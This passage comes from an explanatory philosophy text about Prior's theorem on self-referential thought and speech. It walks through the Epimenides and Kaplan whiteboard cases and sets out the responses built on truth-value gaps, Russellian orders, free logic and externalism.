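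If he has no other thought at that moment, then by Prior's theorem he cannot be thinking this. But he would notice nothing unusual, and might go home without discovering his mistake. Prior readily accepted that the number on a door can affect whether a thought is *true*, but found it much harder to accept that it can determine whether a man has the thought at all. He considered such cases worse than the simple Liar, because an intelligent person trained in logic could easily think about someone else as Mr X does about Mr Y. Perhaps nobody ever thinks that whatever he is now thinking is false, since even a stupid person would see that this defeats itself.

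Prior rejected the suggestion that Mr X is really thinking about Room 6, where Mr Y is. Suppose instead that Mr X had gone into Room 9, and knew it, but still wrongly believed that Mr Y was in Room 7. We would say without hesitation that his thought was about Room 7. He would be wrong if a sensible stranger with true thoughts was sitting there, and right by luck if it was another idiot. It would be arbitrary to say that his thought is about a different room in the original story just to avoid a paradox.

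It would help if Mr X also thought, at six o'clock, that he was thinking this. That second thought would be true and would occur in Room 7, so his thought about the room would be plainly false. But this does not work for fear. If Mr X seems to fear that nothing feared in Room 7 is the case, he may also think that he has this fear, but that thought is not a fear, so it cannot be the other, correct fear that the theorem requires.

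Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, raised a related objection in *A Note on Self-Referential Statements* (1964). He admired Prior's liberal approach, which rejects self-referential statements only when necessary, but complained that it lets contingent facts decide whether a statement has a meaning. On his reading of Prior, Epimenides' statement is meaningful only if some Cretan has told the truth. Logic requires us to call the statement false whenever it is meaningful, and Rescher found it anomalous that a contingent fact could make such a statement meaningless.

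Prior thought that what Epimenides tries to say makes perfect sense and can even be true, so "meaningless" is not quite his view. But Rescher's complaint still applies, because whether Epimenides succeeds in saying it depends on what other Cretans happen to have said.

Prior wrote that he had been driven to his conclusion "very unwillingly", and that his terms were the best he could find. He argued that thinking and fearing relate us to the real world, so we must accept that facts about that world will sometimes block them, and that we will learn through logic where these "blockages" are. If it is a fact that nobody in Room 7 is assenting to any fact, then nobody in Room 7 is assenting to that one. "There just isn't any way round this, is there?" he asked. The one exception he allowed was to sort facts into orders and deny that there are any plain facts, but he did not think this worthwhile,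 because it would make countless other things impossible to say or think.

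## Can Prior's conclusion be avoided, and at what cost?

Suppose that at midnight the American philosopher David Kaplan writes one sentence on an empty whiteboard: "Everything Kaplan writes on a whiteboard at midnight is false." If he has thereby written that everything he writes on a whiteboard at midnight is false, then by Prior's theorem he has written at least two things, one of them true. But the board has only one sentence on it, and that sentence seems to express only one thing. This example, from Bacon and colleagues, is harder to dismiss than the Cretan case because checking what was written requires only looking at the board, not knowing what Cretans said over several centuries.

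The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016), in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, describes trying something like this. On the natural description, he visibly wrote at 8.45 one morning that whatever he visibly wrote at 8.45 was not so, and he wrote nothing else. Unlike Church, he doesn't mind logic supplying surprising information, but he worries that the theorem seems to yield a false prediction about an easily observed event.

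Prior would answer that there is ink on the board but that the sentence only seems to say something. Bacon and his co-authors therefore put "seems" into the example. Suppose it seems at midnight that Kaplan is writing that everything he seems to be writing is false. By the theorem, there must then be something true that he also seems to be writing. Prior can no longer contrast what Kaplan seems to write with what he really writes. Unless there is such a truth, he has to deny that Kaplan even seems to be writing this. Dustin Tucker's *Propositions and Paradoxes* (2011) makes a similar point about trying. If everything else that Cretans try to say is false, then Epimenides cannot even try to say that everything a Cretan tries to say is false.

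Tucker also describes a thought that he believes he once had on its own. It was that everything he was then thinking was false if and only if somebody else would later think, hope or fear something. If anybody else later does, Tucker's thought is true exactly when it is false. By Prior's logic, then, Tucker's thought and a later thought by somebody else cannot both occur. If Tucker's occurred, nobody else has had a thought since. If other people's later thoughts instead prevented his, then a thought can fail to occur because of something that has not happened yet.

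These are good reasons to want the theorem to be false, but anyone who rejects it must reject a step in its proof. Let L now be the claim that everything written on the board is false. Prior applied L to itself, found that L implies its own negation, concluded that L is false, and inferred that something on the board is true.

Rejecting the last inference, as intuitionists would, does not help. They accept that something exists only if there is a way to produce an example, and knowing that not everything on the board is false does not tell them which item is true. But if L is the only thing on the board and L is false, then everything on the board is false, so L is true. Intuitionists accept every step of that argument. In *An Unconstructivisable Paradox*, Rashed Ahmad (2026) quotes a conjecture by the logician Neil Tennant that the trouble a paradox reveals "will afflict the intuitionist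 just as seriously as it does the classicist". Ahmad offers a counterexample to the general conjecture, but it is right about the whiteboard.

### Statements with no truth value

Mackie considered the case that logic supposedly rules out, in which Epimenides says that nothing said by a Cretan is the case, and no Cretan ever says anything else. The remark's being true would then consist in its not being true, and vice versa, so there is nothing for its truth or untruth to consist in. Mackie called such a remark indeterminate. Epimenides has made it, and it is still meaningful, but in these circumstances it raises no real issue.

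On this view, "L is false" does not follow from "L implies its own negation", because that inference assumes that L is either true or not true. A weaker theorem still holds: if a Cretan says that nothing said by a Cretan is the case, *and his remark is not indeterminate*, then Cretans say at least two things. So Epimenides can speak without anyone else having to speak, as Hume's principle requires.

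Mackie also obtained the favouritism that Prior had wanted in Buridan's example. All four speakers say what they seem to say, and only D's remark, that truths and falsehoods are equal in number, is indeterminate. Mackie then changed the example so that B says something false. This makes D's remark a truth-teller, which can consistently be either true or false. If it is true, there are two truths and two falsehoods, and if it is false, there is one truth and three falsehoods. Under Prior's logic, D can now say something, although his remark is just as empty as before. It is hard to see why the paradoxical kind of emptiness should stop him from saying anything if this kind does not.

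Prior replied that Mackie had only moved the contradiction from Epimenides to the people commenting on him. If Epimenides' remark is indeterminate, it is not true. No other Cretan remark is true either, so nothing said by a Cretan is true. But Epimenides said the same thing, so if the commentator is right, Epimenides was right too. Prior complained that Mackie's answer left undone "the job of being rigorously rational even about irrationality".

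Mackie took the objection seriously. He imagined a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first is "Two and two make five", and the second denies that any sentence on the sheet, taken in its standard meaning, makes a true statement. He could not call the second sentence true, and if he said it was not true, he would be asserting the same thing as the sentence itself. He concluded that we must not say that either, because there is no fact about whether the second sentence is true. This position is consistent but uncomfortable, and Mackie wrote that he was not sure he had succeeded.

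Kripke applied truth-value gaps to sentences. Tucker extends them to propositions, because some versions of the paradox contain no sentences. Suppose that Ann fears that everything Bob hopes is false, and Bob hopes that everything Ann fears is true. Suppose also that all of Ann's other fears are true and all of Bob's other hopes are false. If this fear of Ann's is true, then Bob's hope is false, so something Ann fears is not true, and it can only be this fear, which is a contradiction. If her fear is false, then something Bob hopes is true, and it can only be this hope, so everything Ann fears is true, including this fear, which is again a contradiction. Tucker's solution is that her fear and his hope are neither true nor false.

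It is harder to explain how a proposition could lack a truth value than how a sentence could. A sentence might lack one because it fails to express a proposition, but philosophers introduced propositions partly to be the things that are true or false. Tucker adds that if a proposition lacks a truth value, then the proposition *that it lacks a truth value* must lack one too, or a new version of the paradox appears. The central claims of the theory are therefore not true. With sentences, a theorist might hope to state those claims truly in a richer language, but no language can do this if the propositions themselves are not true.

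### Propositions in orders

Russell's solution, *ramification*, keeps every proposition true or false and stops the proof earlier. It sorts propositions into orders. Those of order 0 do not generalise about propositions at all, those of order 1 may generalise about propositions of order 0, and so on upwards. Kaplan cannot write that *everything* he writes is false. The closest he can come is:

*Everything of order 0 that Kaplan writes on a whiteboard at midnight is false.*

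This proposition is of order 1, so it does not apply to itself, and the first step of Prior's argument fails. If nothing else is written on the board, the board contains no propositions of order 0, and what Kaplan wrote is true simply because there is nothing to make it false.

Universal instantiation must therefore fail, since what holds for every proposition of order 0 need not hold for one of order 1. Bacon and colleagues adapt a theorem by J. H. Harris to show that this is unavoidable. If the quantifiers "for every p of order 0" and "for every p of order 1" both satisfied the rule in full, they would be logically equivalent, and the two orders would no longer be distinct.

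The best-known drawback of this theory is that we seem unable to speak about all propositions. For example, "every proposition has an order" has to mean "every proposition of order *n* has an order", for some particular *n*, so it does not express what a believer in orders wants to assert. Tucker points out that the difficulty also affects thought, because nobody can even intend to make the unrestricted claim.

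Like Tarski's levels, ramification rules out far more than it needs to, since it never lets the Epimenides statement apply to itself, even when that would be harmless. Tucker therefore proposes a "compressed" version, in which a proposition moves to a higher order only when leaving it lower would produce a contradiction. If Cretans are ordinarily truthful, the Epimenides statement stays at the lowest order, applies to itself and is false. It moves up only if no other Cretan ever tells the truth.

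This comes much closer to ordinary speech, but it does not guarantee that any one order contains every proposition. It is also unclear where the orders come from. Tucker thinks we would have to be able to work them out from a speaker's state of mind. But in Tucker's version, the order of what Epimenides says depends on the honesty of Cretans he may never have met.

### Writing that L without writing anything

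If the restriction on universal instantiation is what stops the proof, we could adopt it without the orders. *Free logic* does this. In ordinary logic, "Everything is so-and-so" implies that any particular thing we name is so-and-so. Free logic requires the extra premise that there is such a thing. We can then put L in place of p only if there is such a proposition as L, which someone who wants to block Prior's proof denies.

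Bacon and his co-authors compare this with names that refer to nothing. Alice can say that Pegasus flies even though there is nothing that she said flies. Similarly, Kaplan can write that everything he writes is false even though there is nothing that he wrote. Prior agreed that there was nothing Kaplan wrote, and inferred from this that Kaplan did not write *that L*. Free logic blocks the inference, so we can describe the whiteboard as anyone in the room would. Free logic works equally well when Kaplan only seems to write.

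The drawback is that many useful inferences now need the extra premise. "Kaplan thinks that snow is white" no longer implies, by logic alone, that there is something Kaplan thinks. Generalisations also become weaker. If there is no such proposition as L, the claim that whatever anybody knows is true does not imply that if somebody knows that L, then L. Asserting every instance separately would cover only what our language can express, and people may know things that it cannot express.

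Another question is which propositions are missing. L is built from ordinary parts with "not", "if … then", "Kaplan writes that" and "for every p". If each of these always made a proposition out of propositions, there would be a proposition that L. So at least one must sometimes fail to. One suggestion is that the failure lies with attitude verbs, such as "writes", "thinks" and "fears". The step from "He thinks that L" to "There is something he thinks" would then fail because of what these verbs do, and reasoning without such verbs could go on as before.

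This solution is attractively limited, but its defender must choose which sentences fail to express a proposition. If all sentences with attitude verbs fail, then nobody who reports another person's opinion expresses a proposition, which is far too drastic. If only the paradoxical ones fail, then which propositions there are depends on the circumstances. Suppose an ordinary critic says that everything the Pope says is false. He has surely expressed a proposition. But if the critic were himself the Pope, and this were his only remark, there would be no such proposition. Whether there is a proposition for him to think would then depend on the result of a papal election, much as in the case Prior found hard to believe, where whether a man has a thought depends on the number on a door.

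Some very similar surprises remain in free logic. Suppose that the basic physical facts fix everything else, including what people think. Then some immensely complicated physical proposition, F, is true in exactly the circumstances where everything Kaplan thinks is false. F is only about physical matters, so there is no reason to deny that it exists. Now suppose Kaplan thinks F and nothing else. If F is true, then everything he thinks is false, so F is false. If F is false, then something he thinks is true, and it can only be F. So even in free logic, he cannot think F and nothing else.

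Another of their examples makes no assumption about physics. It seems possible that Kaplan thinks at least one thing, and that everything he thinks has the same truth value as "Everything Kaplan thinks is false". But if the things he thinks are true, that sentence is false, and if they are false, it is true. Anyone who adopts free logic has to accept that this harmless-looking situation is impossible. Bacon and his co-authors conclude that a person who can accept this might as well accept Prior's theorem and keep the stronger logic.

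### More than one thing in one sentence

Another response accepts every step of the proof but disputes the description of the whiteboard. On this view, Kaplan has used the one sentence on the board to write two or more things. Bacon and his co-authors trace the view to the medieval logician Thomas Bradwardine. They ask what the additional things are, which is a fair question because the theorem requires one of them to be true.

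One possible answer for belief is that anyone who believes something also believes everything that follows from it. Logical truths follow from anything, so anyone with a false belief would also have some true ones. This answer is much less convincing for writing or speech, because it implies that a man who says only that two and two are five has also said something true. It also implies that Cohen's policeman, who testified that everything the prisoner says is false, would be wrong if the prisoner had said anything at all.

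A similar view is that Kaplan wrote only one thing, but not the thing he seemed to write. Its defenders must also explain what he wrote. Both views also have trouble with the examples that use "seems". Defenders of the first must say that Kaplan seemed to write several things, when he plainly seemed to write one, and defenders of the second must deny that he even seemed to write that everything he seemed to write was false.

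### Keeping the logic and blaming the verbs

Williamson admits that Prior's theorem looks false, but he would still keep it. Scientists use universal instantiation whenever they apply a general claim to a particular case. If we restrict the rule, a derivation in physics may need an extra premise that certain propositions exist. To justify that premise, a physicist might have to add that the rule fails only where thought or speech is involved, and that the phenomenon being explained involves neither. Williamson calls these "odd-looking assumptions for an explanation in physics". He prefers to keep the logic simple and strong and to put the complications into our account of writing, thinking and fearing. Complications there would do less damage, because most theories in the natural sciences do not mention these activities.

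This is a good argument against free logic, but it does not explain what happened at 8.45. Williamson says he has no full explanation, but suggests looking for one in an *externalist* theory of content, on which what a person thinks depends partly on facts outside his mind. Some of the conditions for having a thought may be hidden from the thinker and from everyone around him. That would make the case of the man in Room 7 less mysterious, since he could not notice that a condition had failed. But an externalist would still have to explain why this particular condition matters, and Williamson concedes that we are "very far from completely removing" the sting of Prior's results.

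Bacon and his co-authors reluctantly lean towards the same view, but they do not think that accepting the theorem settles the matter. Suppose a dying man who has never spoken is about to seem to say that everything he has ever seemed to say is false. Logic will not stop him from making the sounds, prevent his audience from hearing them, or keep him alive until he seems to say something else. Once he has made the sounds, we still need a correct description of what he has done.

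They suggest that a verb such as "writes" or "thinks" may stand for a whole family of relations that we fail to tell apart. Suppose that "writes" can mean either writes₁ or writes₂, and that Kaplan writes₂ that everything he writes₁ is false. To derive a contradiction, Prior would need the premise that Kaplan writes₁ this, but we know only that he writes₂ it. What he writes₂ can therefore be true without contradiction. The theorem still holds for each relation, but the case no longer seems to refute it. The levels resemble Russell's but belong to the verbs, so "for every p" keeps its full range and we can still speak about all propositions.

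But people who say that Kaplan wrote something do not think they are choosing between several relations, and it is unclear what would determine which one they mean. The theorem also still applies if Q is "In some sense or other, Kaplan writes that". If Kaplan writes, in some sense or other, that everything he writes in any sense is false, then he must also have written something true. A defender of this approach has to accept that result or explain why nobody can talk about all the senses at once.
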